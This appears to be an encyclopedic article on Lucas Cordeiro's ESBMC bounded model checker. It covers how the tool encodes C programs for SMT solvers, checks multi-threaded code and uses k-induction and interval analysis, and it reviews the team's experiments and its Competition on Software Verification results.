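# Lucas Cordeiro and the ESBMC bounded model checker

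## How ESBMC began and how it checks a program

ESBMC, the Efficient SMT-Based Context-Bounded Model Checker, is an open-source program that looks for errors in other programs. It takes source code in C, C++ or one of several other languages and searches for an input that makes the code read past the end of an array, follow an invalid pointer, divide by zero or break a condition the programmer wrote into it. Lucas Cordeiro, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, began ESBMC around 2009 as a doctoral student at the University of Southampton and still leads its development. The project page lists four partner universities: Manchester, Southampton, the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil and Stellenbosch in South Africa.

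### Bounded model checking

A test runs a program on one input. Bounded model checking covers all inputs at once, but only for runs up to a fixed length. The checker writes out the body of each loop k times (k is the bound), turns the resulting loop-free program into a logical formula and passes the formula to a solver. This formula, the verification condition, has a solution exactly when some run within the bound breaks the property that the user wants to check. In its general form it reads:

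```
I(s0) ∧ γ(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ γ(sk-1,sk) ∧ (¬φ(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sk))
```

Each s is a state of the program, which consists of the current position in the code and the values of all variables. I holds for the states in which the program can start, γ holds between a state and any state that can follow it, and φ is the property. A solution is therefore a chain of states from the start of the program to the error. This chain is the counterexample, which a programmer can use for debugging.

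The oldest kind of solver for this job is a SAT solver, which decides whether a formula made of true/false variables can be true. In the talk *ESBMC*, Denis Nicole (2013), a member of the Southampton team, gave the example (x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ ¬x1, which is true when all three variables are false. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays and fixed-width machine words. Nicole's SMT example sets c to b + 2, writes 3 into an array a at position b, then reads the array at position c − 2 and requires some function f to give different results for the value read and for c − b + 1.

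Since c − 2 equals b, the read returns the 3 just written there. The expression c − b + 1 is also 3. The formula therefore requires f(3) to differ from f(3), so no values of a, b and c satisfy it. An SMT solver has built in everything needed to work this out: arithmetic, a rule about arrays and the rule that a function gives equal results for equal arguments.

The checker gives programs to the solver the same way. Nicole used the example of a loop that adds i·i to j for i = 1, 2, 3, followed by the assertion that j equals 14. Unrolling the loop turns the assignments into equations (j1 = j0 + 1·1, and so on through j3), and the checker adds the negation of the assertion, j3 ≠ 14. The equations have no solution because 1 + 4 + 9 is 14, so the assertion holds.

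That loop stops after three rounds. If a loop runs 10,000 times and the bound is 10, the formula doesn't cover an error in round 5,000, so "no error up to bound k" doesn't rule one out. ESBMC can detect this situation by adding an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body, which fails if the loop could still continue. When all of these assertions pass, the result covers every run of the program. *Context-Bounded Model Checking with ESBMC 1.17*, by Cordeiro, Morse and colleagues, describes their entry for the first Competition on Software Verification, held in 2012. The tool proved 30 of the competition's programs correct with unwinding assertions on. With them off, the setting the team used in the competition, it rightly reported 121 programs as correct, though the team noted that such an answer is not a full proof.

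If every loop has a maximum number of iterations, raising k to cover the longest loop would also make the check complete. But the formula grows with every copy of a loop body, and for complex programs the solver runs out of time or memory first. The team later added k-induction, a proof rule that extends a result about k steps to runs of any length.

### From CBMC to ESBMC

Cordeiro started from existing code, the C Bounded Model Checker (CBMC), which Edmund Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda had presented in 2004. CBMC did bounded model checking for C with a SAT solver. To use a SAT solver, it has to break every number into its bits. A 32-bit variable becomes 32 true/false variables, and an addition becomes the logical equivalent of an adder circuit. In *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (July 2009), Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva listed three drawbacks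 of this approach. Complicated expressions lead to very large formulas, the formulas grow with the size of the program's arrays, and the translation loses the structure of the original code, which the solver could have used to simplify the problem.

To address this, they built ESW-CBMC. It kept CBMC's front end, which reads C and produces the conditions to check, unchanged. They added a new back end that translates those conditions for an SMT solver and represents additions and arrays directly.

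Armando, Mantovani and Platania had already published a paper in 2006 on checking software with "SMT solvers instead of SAT solvers", and their prototype, SMT-CBMC, did this for C programs. Cordeiro and his co-authors used SMT-CBMC's benchmark programs for part of their evaluation and thanked Platania for discussions about the tool. They could fairly claim to cover more of the C language. SMT-CBMC handled linear arithmetic, arrays, records and machine words, but not bit shifts or the multiplication of two variables, and it did not check for overflow. ESW-CBMC handled all of these, which matter in code for set-top boxes and medical devices, and its developers reported that it scaled better than either older tool.

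By November 2009 the program had its present name, ESBMC, then short for "Efficient SMT-Based Bounded Model Checker" (Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva, 2009, *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking*). The full name later included the word "context", which refers to the tool's limit on how often a run may switch between threads.

The November paper was about using the checker during development, when code changes every day and rechecking all of it is impractical. Cordeiro and colleagues proposed checking only the functions that programmers had changed, skipping a changed function if a solver could prove it equivalent to the old version, and using existing tests to guide the search. One of their cases was the software for a pulse oximeter, a device that measures heart rate and blood oxygen. Its programmers had declared a circular buffer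 as an array of characters but stored integers in it. Seven unit tests missed the problem because their values fit into a character. The researchers replaced the fixed test values with arbitrary integers, excluded the range that the tests had already covered, and found two bugs, an overflow and an underflow.

### How ESBMC represents numbers, pointers and memory

The 2009 back end supported three SMT solvers, CVC3, Boolector and Z3, and let the user choose between them, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. Boolector had no theory for records or unlimited integers, and CVC3 could not divide machine words. Z3 supported most of the operations that C programs need, so the team continued with it but kept the others. The project page now lists seven solvers. The default, according to the ESBMC website, is Bitwuzla, which specialises in machine words and floating-point numbers.

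Another choice was how to represent integers. An `int` in C usually has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. A solver can treat it as a 32-bit word or as a mathematical integer with no upper limit. Cordeiro and colleagues found that their solvers handled most conditions faster with unlimited integers, but the results are less accurate. Their example is the claim that if a and b are both positive, then a + b is positive. This is always true of mathematical integers but not of 32-bit words. If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, the sum wraps round to −294,967,296 on ordinary hardware. A checker that uses unlimited integers would therefore approve an assertion that can fail on a real machine.

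ESW-CBMC left this decision to the user, through an option at the start of a run. It could also add explicit overflow checks for signed arithmetic, which require each result to lie between the smallest and largest values of its type. The November version made the decision automatically. It began with integers and reals and searched the program for operations on single bits or conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. If it found any, it switched the variables involved to machine words, with Boolector as the solver if the program had no pointers and Z3 if it did.

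A program that multiplies two 8-bit numbers by shifting and adding, which the November paper borrowed from the CBMC authors, shows why such operations force the switch. When a solver works with unlimited integers, it may have no definition of "shift right by one" and treat it as an unknown function, knowing only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It can then pick results for the shift that no computer would produce, which make the correct program appear to multiply wrongly.

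A pointer in C is an address, and a program can do arithmetic on it. ESW-CBMC represents each pointer as a pair consisting of the object it points into and an index within that object. If p points to the start of a two-element array, its index is 0. The expression `p + 2` keeps the same object but raises the index to 2, which is outside the array, so the checker can detect the error by comparing two small numbers. It also checks that a pointer refers to the correct object. CBMC already used a similar scheme but had to join both parts into one string of bits. The November version extended ESW-CBMC's scheme to memory that a program requests while it runs. Each block gets a serial number and a bit that records whether it is still in use, which the checker uses to catch a program that accesses memory after freeing it.

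ESW-CBMC was weak at handling fractions. The July paper lists floating-point arithmetic among its supported features, but the tool replaced floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which have a set number of digits after the point. This format represents 0.75 exactly but 0.1 only approximately. In November, the authors acknowledged that some numbers lose precision this way, but said they had seen no false alarms from it in their benchmarks. ESBMC has since gained support for the standard floating-point format.

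### A worked example: the two-element array

Both 2009 papers use the same tiny program to show the whole translation. Here it is with comments on when each access to the array is legal:

```c
int a[2], i, x;
if (x == 0)
    a[i] = 0;            // legal if i is 0 or 1
else
    a[i + 2] = 1;        // legal if i is -2 or -1
assert(a[i + 1] == 1);   // legal if i is -1 or 0
```

The program never gives i or x a value, so the checker has to allow for every possible value of both.

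The front end first rewrites all control flow as jumps (the developers call the result a GOTO program). It then unrolls any loops and gives each assignment a new variable name, so that a0 is the array at the start and a1, a2 and so on are later versions of it. What comes out is a set of constraints, C, that describe what the program does:

| Constraint | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| g1 = (x = 0) | g1 records which branch the program takes |
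| a1 = store(a0, i, 0) | the array after the first branch |
| a2 = a0 | the second branch starts from the original array |
| a3 = store(a2, i + 2, 1) | the array after the second branch |
| a4 = ite(g1, a1, a3) | "if g1 then a1, else a3": the array after both branches meet |

store(a, i, v) is a copy of array a with the value v at position i, and select(a, i) is the value at position i of a.

The properties, P, come next, and there are seven. Each of the three array accesses contributes two, that its index is at least 0 and that it is below 2. The seventh is the programmer's own assertion, select(a4, i + 1) = 1. The tool has to state the array bounds explicitly because the store operation has none, so the solver would otherwise accept a write to position 2 of a two-element array.

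The solver checks whether "C and not P" can be satisfied, meaning that some run follows the program and breaks at least one property. One such run has i = 0 and x = 1. Then g1 is false, so the program takes the second branch and writes to a[2]. The array has only a[0] and a[1], so the check i + 2 < 2 fails. The solver returns these values, and the tool turns them into a counterexample.

The formula in the papers omits the conditions that limit each check to its own branch. It joins all seven properties, including i ≥ 0 from the first branch and i + 2 < 2 from the second. No number satisfies both, so the formula, read literally, would give an array-bounds error for every input, even on runs that never reach the faulty line. For the second branch, the full condition is "if x is not 0, then i + 2 is at least 0 and below 2". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that CBMC's front end attaches such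 branch conditions to every property, but they did not print them here.

The program can fail even when the index is valid. With i = −1 and x = 1, it writes 1 to a[1], which is legal, and then asserts that a[0] is 1. Nothing has set a[0], so the solver can assign it a value other than 1, which makes the assertion fail.

The constraint a2 = a0 only gives an old array a new name. In November the team had the tool remove such duplicates before calling the solver, which saved at most 1% of the running time. They suspected that the solvers were already removing them.

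### People, institutions and versions

In 2009 Cordeiro and Bernd Fischer were at Southampton and João Marques-Silva was at University College Dublin. By the 2012 competition Cordeiro had moved to the Federal University of Amazonas in Manaus, while Fischer, Denis Nicole and Jeremy Morse worked on the tool in Southampton. ESBMC's *News* from those years records a Royal Society grant for the exchange between the two cities. According to Nicole's 2013 talk, Fischer was at Stellenbosch, and the group with Cordeiro in Manaus included Mikhail Ramalho, who published as Mikhail Gadelha. An older ESBMC site lists Gadelha and Felipe Monteiro, also from the Amazonas group, first on the 2018 paper on version 5.0, along with Morse, Cordeiro, Fischer and Nicole. The centre of the work then moved to Manchester with Cordeiro. The 2024 paper on version 7.4 has twelve authors, including Gadelha, Cordeiro,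 and Rafael Menezes, Xianzhiyu Li, Kunjian Song and Franz Brauße from the Manchester group.

The fullest account of Cordeiro's own career is a survey he co-wrote. In *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) cover the tool's history, competition record and use in industry. They disclose that Cordeiro is the lead developer and a co-founder of VeriBee, a company that grew out of the project, and that 26 of the survey's 107 sources come from the ESBMC team or its institutional pages. They advise readers to check the competition results and the original papers, which is sensible because the survey contains errors. For example, it cites Z3, MathSAT, Yices and Bitwuzla for the solvers that ESBMC supported "from the outset", but the 2009 paper used CVC3, Boolector and Z3. The survey is useful for dates and careers, but its figures need to be checked against a second source.

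ESBMC 1.3, released in March 2010, could check programs with several threads, and a search for memory leaks followed that October. By 2013, Nicole reported, the team had made the tool much faster by replacing the internal program representation inherited from CBMC, which stored everything as text. The developers offered ready-made binaries for the 2012 competition. The source code of version 2.0 came out on 22 June 2015, according to the old ESBMC page at Amazonas, but was still subject to the licence terms of CBMC's code base and of the solvers. Most of the code is now under the Apache License 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use.

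Dantas and colleagues write that version 5.0 re-engineered almost every component of ESBMC and replaced most of what remained of CBMC. The project page still calls ESBMC a fork of CBMC 2.9, the 2008 version, while the website says the two tools share an ancestry but have since diverged greatly. For example, ESBMC now uses the Clang compiler to read C and C++.

Version 7.0 followed in September 2022, according to ESBMC's *News*. The survey dates from May 2026 but covers the tool only up to version 7.7. An ESBMC packaging guide from December 2025 already covered 7.11, and by March 2026 the developers' instructions in ESBMC's *Releases* used 8.1 as their example. The newest release on record is 8.4, which Homebrew, a software catalogue for macOS and Linux, listed as the stable version on its *esbmc* page in August 2026.

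## The developers' experiments on encoding, threads and loops

### Encoding: SAT against SMT in 2009

In the July 2009 paper, Cordeiro and colleagues compared their new tool, ESW-CBMC, with CBMC 2.9 on 22 C programs, with a limit of 3,600 seconds for each property. The programs came from standard collections of embedded software and from an NXP set-top box. Both tools had the same conditions to check because they used the same front end, so any difference in speed had to come from the back end.

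ESW-CBMC was faster on 16 programs and CBMC on five, with one tie. The most important differences were on five programs that CBMC could not finish. CBMC ran out of memory on lms, a signal-processing filter, and on fft1k, a Fourier transform, while ESW-CBMC took 132.84 and 2,337.88 seconds respectively. On ludcmp, which factors a matrix, ESW-CBMC settled all 88 properties in 1.46 seconds, while CBMC settled 87 and timed out on the last one.

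The new back end helped in different ways on these programs. On lms, ESW-CBMC spent 132.6 seconds building the formula and 0.24 seconds solving it, so the new back end helped by letting the formula fit into memory. On ludcmp, CBMC built its formula in 4.52 seconds, but then the SAT solver got stuck.

A cache may account for some of the improvement. ESW-CBMC stored expressions it had already translated, which helps with a Fourier transform that computes the same address 1,024 times. The experiment included no run with the cache off, so the cache's effect cannot be separated from that of the SMT encoding.

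Cordeiro and colleagues wrote that CBMC was faster only on exStbResolution, part of the set-top box software (590.93 seconds against 1,430.47), and that the remaining times were very close. They overlooked jfdctint, a JPEG routine, on which CBMC was also faster than ESW-CBMC, though by less than two seconds (1.22 against 2.86). The experiment is good evidence that the new back end could handle programs that were too hard for the old one, but both tools found the same three errors, one each in jfdctint, blit and pocsag.

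The comparison with SMT-CBMC, the older SMT-based prototype, is harder to read. Cordeiro and colleagues claimed a consistent 20- to 40-fold gain, but they got it with Z3, while SMT-CBMC ran with a different solver, CVC3. They also ran ESW-CBMC with CVC3, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the times in seconds for the five programs that all three combinations finished:

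| Program | SMT-CBMC, CVC3 | ESW-CBMC, CVC3 | ESW-CBMC, Z3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BubbleSort | 94.5 | 28.27 | 2.03 |
| SelectionSort | 66.52 | 8.48 | 0.83 |
| BellmanFord | 13.62 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Prim | 18.36 | 16.88 | 0.48 |
| SumArray | 113.8 | 1.22 | 4.74 |

On BubbleSort, the new tool accounts for a speedup of about 3 times and the new solver for a further 14 times. With the same solver, the tool's speedup ranges from 1.1 times on Prim to 93 times on SumArray. Switching to Z3 made ESW-CBMC slower on SumArray. The new tool was therefore faster, but by widely varying amounts, and the choice of solver often mattered more. On an audio encoder, ESW-CBMC took 5.49 seconds with Z3 and 738.86 seconds with Boolector. All the times in the paper come from single runs.

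### Threads: limiting the number of switches

Threads are parts of a program that run side by side and share variables. The program's behavior can depend on the order in which their steps run. Each possible order is called an interleaving, and each change from one thread to another is called a context switch.

The number of interleavings grows very fast. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, the number of ways to choose ten of 20 places for the first thread's steps. Only 20 of these interleavings switch between threads at most twice. Two of them have a single switch, since either thread can finish before the other starts. In the other 18, one thread pauses after one of its first nine steps and resumes once the other has run from start to finish. Allowing a third switch raises the total to 182.

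Qadeer and Rehof (2004) proposed this kind of limit, called a context bound, in *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software*, before ESBMC existed. Cordeiro and Fischer (2011) applied it to C programs in *Verifying Multi-threaded Software using SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checking*, reasoning that most thread bugs in real applications need only a few context switches to appear.

In their slides, Cordeiro and Fischer used a program in which one thread sets val1 to 1 and then val2 to val1 + 1, with a separate lock around each step. A second thread reads both variables and asserts that val2 equals val1 + 1. ESBMC first tries an order in which the reader gets val1, the writer finishes, and the reader then gets val2. The assertion holds in this order. In the next order, the reader runs without interruption after the writer has set only val1. It gets 1 for val1 and 0 for val2, so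 the assertion fails and the search stops.

In lazy exploration, ESBMC treats the possible thread interleavings as a tree, follows one branch to its end and gives the solver a formula for that interleaving alone. If the solver finds no error, ESBMC goes back to the last fork with an unexplored branch. It considers switching threads only at steps that involve shared variables or locks. Each formula is small, but ESBMC must call the solver for every interleaving if the program is correct.

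The paper also describes schedule recording, which puts all interleavings into a single formula. Each assignment or assertion gets a condition such as ts2 = 1, meaning that it can happen only if thread 1 runs after the second switch. The solver can choose any values for the ts variables, and each set of values represents a schedule. One solver call is then enough if the formula fits into memory. A variant called underapproximation and widening starts with a formula that allows only one interleaving. If the solver proves there is no error, ESBMC checks whether the proof depended on the constraints that exclude other interleavings. If so, it removes the constraints that the proof used and tries again.

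Cordeiro and Fischer admitted that lazy exploration looks naive, and its speed surprised them. They first compared it with CHESS, a testing tool for C# programs that repeatedly runs a unit test under different schedules. Lazy exploration solved all 18 test cases within the one-hour limit, while CHESS solved seven. In one program with seven threads, only 5 of 39,100 interleavings led to the error, and lazy exploration found the error in 34 seconds. Schedule recording ran out of memory on four of the 18 cases.

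However, for nearly all the faulty programs, Cordeiro and Fischer set the context bound to the smallest number that exposes the bug, which no user would know in advance. They tried higher bounds on one program with six threads. As the bound rose from seven to nine, lazy exploration stayed under a second, while schedule recording took 36 seconds, then 225, and then ran out of memory. This result is encouraging for lazy exploration, but it comes from one program with a bug. On a correct program with two threads, lazy exploration took 1,095 seconds to check 131,072 interleavings at a bound of 17, and ran out of memory at 18.

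The second comparison was with SATABS, a model checker that tries to prove C programs correct without a bound. Lazy exploration gave the right answer on all 21 programs. SATABS clearly did so on two, and a third entry in the results marks a success next to a time-out. It stopped with an internal failure on seven programs and a refinement failure on another five, so the experiment mostly measured which programs SATABS could process. Cordeiro and Fischer acknowledged that SATABS was in some sense attempting a harder problem.

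The largest program, the compression tool bzip2smp, has 6,366 lines. ESBMC checked 8,568 properties of it in 1,800 seconds and found no error, but it unrolled each loop only once and allowed at most nine switches. The result holds only within those bounds, so the program could still contain a bug that needs a tenth switch. ESBMC also treated a statement such as `x = x + 1` as a single step, although on a real machine another thread can change x between the read and the write.

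### Version 7.7: better search and more wrong answers

Version 7.7, from 2025, has a default context bound of three, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their slides for *ESBMC v7.7*. The faulty programs in the CHESS comparison needed a bound of between four and eight. If both versions count switches the same way, the default bound would miss all of those bugs.

Wu and colleagues describe a new search order. The old scheduler always tried the main program first at a switch. The new one first tries threads that started after the current one, which made bug detection about six times as fast. The team also refined partial-order reduction, which skips interleavings that must give the same result. If one thread writes to a and another to b, the order of the writes makes no difference, so ESBMC needs to check only one order. The refinement cut the time for proofs of correctness by 40%.

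Solver reuse was less successful. In this mode, ESBMC calls the solver at every branch, cuts off branches that no run can reach and keeps what the solver has learned for the next call. On 248 programs that ESBMC could check with or without the mode, it reduced the number of interleavings by 53% on average. But the extra calls took more time than they saved, and the team left the mode off by default. The survey by Dantas and colleagues nevertheless lists it among the improvements that reduced verification time.

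The team also revised its check for data races, in which one thread accesses a variable while another is writing to it. ESBMC sets a flag before each write, clears it afterwards and reports a race if any thread accesses the variable while the flag is set. Earlier versions tied each flag to a variable's name, so one memory location could have several flags. Version 7.7 ties each flag to a memory address instead.

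Wu and colleagues measured each change on the thread programs of the 2025 software verification competition:

| Change | Correct proofs | Correct bug reports | Missed bugs | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New scheduler | +66 | +18 | +8 | +7 |
| Solver reuse (off by default) | −3 | +1 | +3 | +6 |
| Partial-order reduction | +16 | −20 | +15 | 0 |
| Data-race check | −5 | +16 | −9 | −14 |
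| Model of the thread library | +31 | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| Version 7.7 as a whole | +97 | +21 | +13 | +10 |

The paper gives the previous version as the baseline, but the slides give version 7.7 without the technique.

The 23 additional wrong answers are a serious drawback. Wu and colleagues explain that ESBMC used to time out on these programs, and they mainly blame the low context bound and a failure to notice when threads share memory through pointers to local variables. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (Menezes, Manino and colleagues, 2024) gives the competition's scoring rule, which awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct bug report, and deducts 32 for a missed bug and 16 for a false alarm. Under this rule, the new correct answers add 215 raw points and the new wrong ones subtract 576. Someone who only wants to find bugs quickly may still prefer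 the new version, but its 13 additional missed bugs make it worse for someone who relies on a verdict of "correct".

### Loops: k-induction

A program that waits for input in an endless loop never reaches a point where unrolling is complete. For such programs ESBMC uses k-induction, which gives the solver three formulas. They use the notation of the general formula for bounded model checking, except that each γ now stands for one pass through the loop, and c(s) means that the loop can continue from state s:

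```
Base case:          I(s0) ∧ γ(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ γ(sk-1,sk) ∧ (¬φ(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sk))
Forward condition:  I(s0) ∧ γ(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ γ(sk-1,sk) ∧ c(sk)
Inductive step:     φ(s0) ∧ … ∧ φ(sk-1) ∧ γ(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ γ(sk-1,sk) ∧ ¬φ(sk)
```

(A run that has left the loop simply stays in its last state.)

The base case is ordinary bounded model checking, and a solution to it is a bug. The forward condition serves the same purpose as the unwinding assertions. If it has no solution, every run ends within k passes, so a base case with no solution covers the whole program. The inductive step leaves out I, so it may begin in any state. A solution to it is a sequence of k good states followed by a bad one. If neither the inductive step nor the base case has a solution, the program is correct for runs of any length, because the first bad state in a run would need k good states before it.

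If the inductive step does have a solution, nothing follows, since the sequence may begin in a state that the program can never reach. ESBMC then increases k and tries again. Sometimes this never helps:

```c
int x = 0, y = 0;
while (nondet()) {               // unknown number of passes
    if (x < 10) x = x + 1;
    if (x == 50 && nondet())     // may happen only if x is 50
        y = 1;
}
assert(y == 0);
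```

The assertion is true, because x never gets past 10. The base case finds no error for any k, and the forward condition always has a solution because the loop could always go round once more. The inductive step can begin with x = 50 and y = 0. From there, x stays at 50, the loop leaves y alone for k − 1 passes, and on the next pass it sets y to 1. This works for every k, so induction never succeeds. (If the loop had to set y as soon as x was 50, k = 2 would be enough, because two good states in a row would rule out x = 50 in the first.)

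The proof lacks a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program enters the loop. If the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 is assumed, the inductive step can no longer start from x = 50, and it succeeds at k = 1.

### Interval analysis

ESBMC can find such invariants by interval analysis, which calculates a range for each variable without calling the solver. In the example, x starts in the range [0, 0]. After one pass the range is [0, 1], and it grows until it reaches [0, 10], where the condition x < 10 stops it. ESBMC then writes the range into the program as an assumption at the loop. For a program this small, the analysis could complete the proof by itself. Since 50 lies outside [0, 10], the line that sets y to 1 is unreachable, and ESBMC can delete it.

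Version 7.4 extended this analysis with contractors, which use a condition in the program to narrow the ranges of its variables (Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues, *ESBMC v7.4*, 2024). For example, if x and y both lie in [0, 10], the condition x + y ≤ 5 narrows both ranges to [0, 5]. The team wrote that contractors still needed a more rigorous evaluation.

Precise ranges take time to calculate, especially in loops with thousands of statements. Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues (2023) explain in the preprint of the same paper that they therefore switched interval arithmetic off for the competition, so the analysis treated the result of any addition as an unknown number. With that setting, the analysis would lose the upper limit on x in the example above, and induction would fail again.

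In the case study of interval analysis, Menezes and colleagues compared several settings on the groups of real benchmark programs that the technique affects most. ESBMC proved 1,991 programs correct without interval arithmetic but only 1,640 with it, because the checker timed out more often. Widening, a shortcut that lets a growing range jump straight to infinity, raised the number to 1,992.

Their main experiment used 9,537 programs from the 2023 competition, with 120 seconds and 6 GB of memory for each:

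| Result | Without intervals | With intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct proofs | 2,611 | 2,789 |
| Correct bug reports | 1,657 | 1,654 |
| Missed bugs | 7 | 7 |
| Time-outs | 5,112 | 4,848 |
| Out of memory | 119 | 208 |

The number of proofs rose by 6.8%. This is probably the source of the "up to 7%" in Dantas and colleagues' paper, although they cite the paper on version 7.4, which doesn't contain that figure. The gain was entirely in proofs, as expected from a technique that rules out impossible states, and it was modest, since ESBMC still reached no verdict on more than half of the programs.

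The effect can be much larger on a single program. Menezes and colleagues also tried ESBMC on Intel firmware that controls processor frequency. The firmware has about 190,000 lines of code, an endless loop and around 300 global variables that record hardware events. ESBMC had reached no verdict after three days without interval analysis, but finished the check in eight hours with it.

ESBMC 7.4 also correctly reported 70 of 153 memory leaks of a particular kind, up from 0 of 134 the year before. It added working models of common mathematical functions. Earlier versions had let functions such as sine return any number, which led to false alarms in neural-network code.

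### Choosing the benchmarks, settings and rivals

The choice of programs can greatly affect the results. In the March 2010 preprint *Bounded Model Checking of Multi-threaded Software using SMT solvers*, Cordeiro and Fischer tested an earlier version of their thread methods on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which several threads compete for shared forks. On a correct version with seven philosophers, lazy exploration took 574.1 seconds. MPOR, a rival method based on partial-order reduction, took 150.8 seconds, which they scaled from published times on a slower machine. On a version with a violation, lazy exploration took 0.3 seconds and MPOR took 1,136.8.

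Cordeiro and Fischer concluded in the preprint that their methods did not scale well to many threads with shared data. The 2011 paper has no results for the philosophers, which it describes as untypical of C programs with threads. That's reasonable, and the paper includes much more realistic programs, but it leaves out one of the clearest cases in which a rival did better.

*Partial Orders for Efficient BMC of Concurrent Software* (2013) presents a competing tool and compares it with ESBMC on benchmarks chosen by that tool's developers. ESBMC took 13.8 seconds on a Fibonacci program, against 3.3 for the new tool, and 609.8 seconds against 0.2 on a set of small litmus tests. It timed out on code from the PostgreSQL database and could not read the code from Linux and the Apache web server. ESBMC's developers now claim on its website that exploring interleavings one by one typically scales better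 than CBMC's single formula when a program has many points at which threads can switch. ESBMC has changed a great deal since 2013, so these results don't refute the claim, but they are a reason to test it.

The comparisons of ESBMC with itself deserve more trust because, for versions 7.4 and 7.7, the developers switched individual techniques on and off, used programs from a public collection and published losses as well as gains. But Menezes and colleagues justified the interval settings of their main experiment with tests on programs from the same collection, so the 6.8% gain would probably be a little smaller on code the developers have never seen.

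## Results in the Competition on Software Verification

In the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), the organisers make most of these choices instead of the developers. They run every tool on the same programs and machines, and they know the right answers in advance. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 15th edition, which had 36,402 tasks in C.

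### Tasks, witnesses and points

Each task pairs a program with one of six properties. In about half of the tasks, the property is that the program never calls a function that marks an error. The others concern invalid memory accesses, memory that the program never frees, overflow of signed integers, data races and endless loops. For each task, a tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. It can report that the property holds, report that it doesn't, or stop without a verdict.

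The tool must usually support its answer with a witness, a file that other tools, called validators, can check. A bug witness describes a run that leads to the error, and a proof witness gives facts, such as loop invariants, that make the proof easier to repeat. Validators have 90 seconds to check a bug witness and five minutes to check a proof witness. If none of them confirms a required witness, a correct answer earns no points. The organisers require no witness for proofs about some kinds of program, including those with arrays or floating-point numbers, because the witness formats and validators can't yet handle them well enough.

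Under the scoring rule given earlier, a wrong answer loses 16 times as many points as a right one gains. If a tool is right with probability p, its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p) for claiming a proof and p − 16(1 − p) for reporting a bug. Both are positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%. Below that threshold, a tool does better on average by giving up, which scores 0.

The score for a larger category is not the sum of the points in it. If a category has k subcategories, and a tool has s1 points on the n1 tasks of the first one, and so on, then:

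```
score = (s1/n1 + … + sk/nk) / k · (n1 + … + nk)
```

Every subcategory thus has the same weight, whether it contains eight tasks or 2,318.

### ESBMC's record from 2012 to 2025

The medals for the early years come from the project's award list, ESBMC's *Intl. Software Verification Competitions (SV-Comp)*. The last column gives the number of awards in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, where they state one:

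| Year | Version | Medals in the project's list | Survey's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 1.17 | Gold in SystemC and Concurrency, bronze overall | 1 |
| 2013 | 1.20 | Silver in BitVectors and Loops, bronze in Concurrency, MemorySafety and overall | – |
| 2014 | 1.22 | Gold in SequentializedConcurrent | – |
| 2015 | 1.24.1 | Gold in BitVectors and Sequentialized, bronze in ControlFlow and Floats | 3 |
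| 2016 | 2.1 | Gold in Arrays, silver in BitVectors | 3 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | Silver and bronze in Falsification Overall | 2 |
| 2018 | 4.6 | None named | 3 |
| 2019 | 6.0 | Bronze in Falsification | 3 |
| 2020 | 6.1 | Bronze in Falsification | 2 |

The two counts agree only for 2017. ESBMC's old news page supports the award list for the other two years, with four medals in 2015 and two in 2016. The project's own pages also differ on the 2019 bronze, which an older page places "in the overall ranking" rather than in Falsification, the category for finding bugs.

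Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC won 35 SV-COMP medals up to 2024. The award list has 19 up to 2020, so ESBMC would have had to win another 16 in four years. Dantas and colleagues credit it with four awards in 2024, but it isn't on the medal lists of SV-COMP (2024) for any of the six main categories for C. UAutomizer won the overall ranking that year, and CPAchecker came second, according to CPAchecker's *Awards*. The website of Ultimate, the family of tools that includes UAutomizer and UTaipan, lists an overall prize for UTaipan, which must be the bronze. These results fit the fourth place overall that Dantas and colleagues report for ESBMC in 2024, but they leave it at most one medal that year, in Falsification, so the total of 35 is unreliable.

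The early medals also came from a much smaller competition. The 2013 benchmark set had 2,315 programs (Beyer, 2013, *Second Competition on Software Verification*), about a sixteenth of the number of C tasks in 2026.

In 2025, ESBMC-kind, ESBMC's k-induction configuration, came second in ReachSafety, the category that tests whether tools can determine if a program ever calls a forbidden function. Beyer and Strejček (2025) report in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* that it scored 8,717 points and CPAchecker scored 10,368. ESBMC-kind ranked fifth overall among the ranked tools, with 18,444 points.

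### The results of 2026

The official rankings leave out inactive tools, which have no team behind them that year, and "meta verifiers", which combine existing tools. With the same exclusions, the scores give ESBMC-kind these places:

| Category | ESBMC-kind | Place | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReachSafety | 11,037 | 2 | CPAchecker, 12,866 |
| MemSafety | 3,309 | 5 | Symbiotic, 4,738 |
| Concurrency | 2,410 | 10 | Deagle, 4,630 |
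| NoOverflows | 9,109 | 5 | UParalizer, 11,049 |
| Termination | 1,074 | 9 | PROTON, 3,368 |
| SoftwareSystems | 14 | 10 | Mopsa, 2,746 |
| Overall | 23,964 | 4 | UAutomizer, 31,472 |

CPAchecker (27,979) and Symbiotic (25,471) also finished ahead of ESBMC-kind overall. Eleven ranked tools took part in all categories. Some winners are specialists, such as Deagle, which entered only Concurrency.

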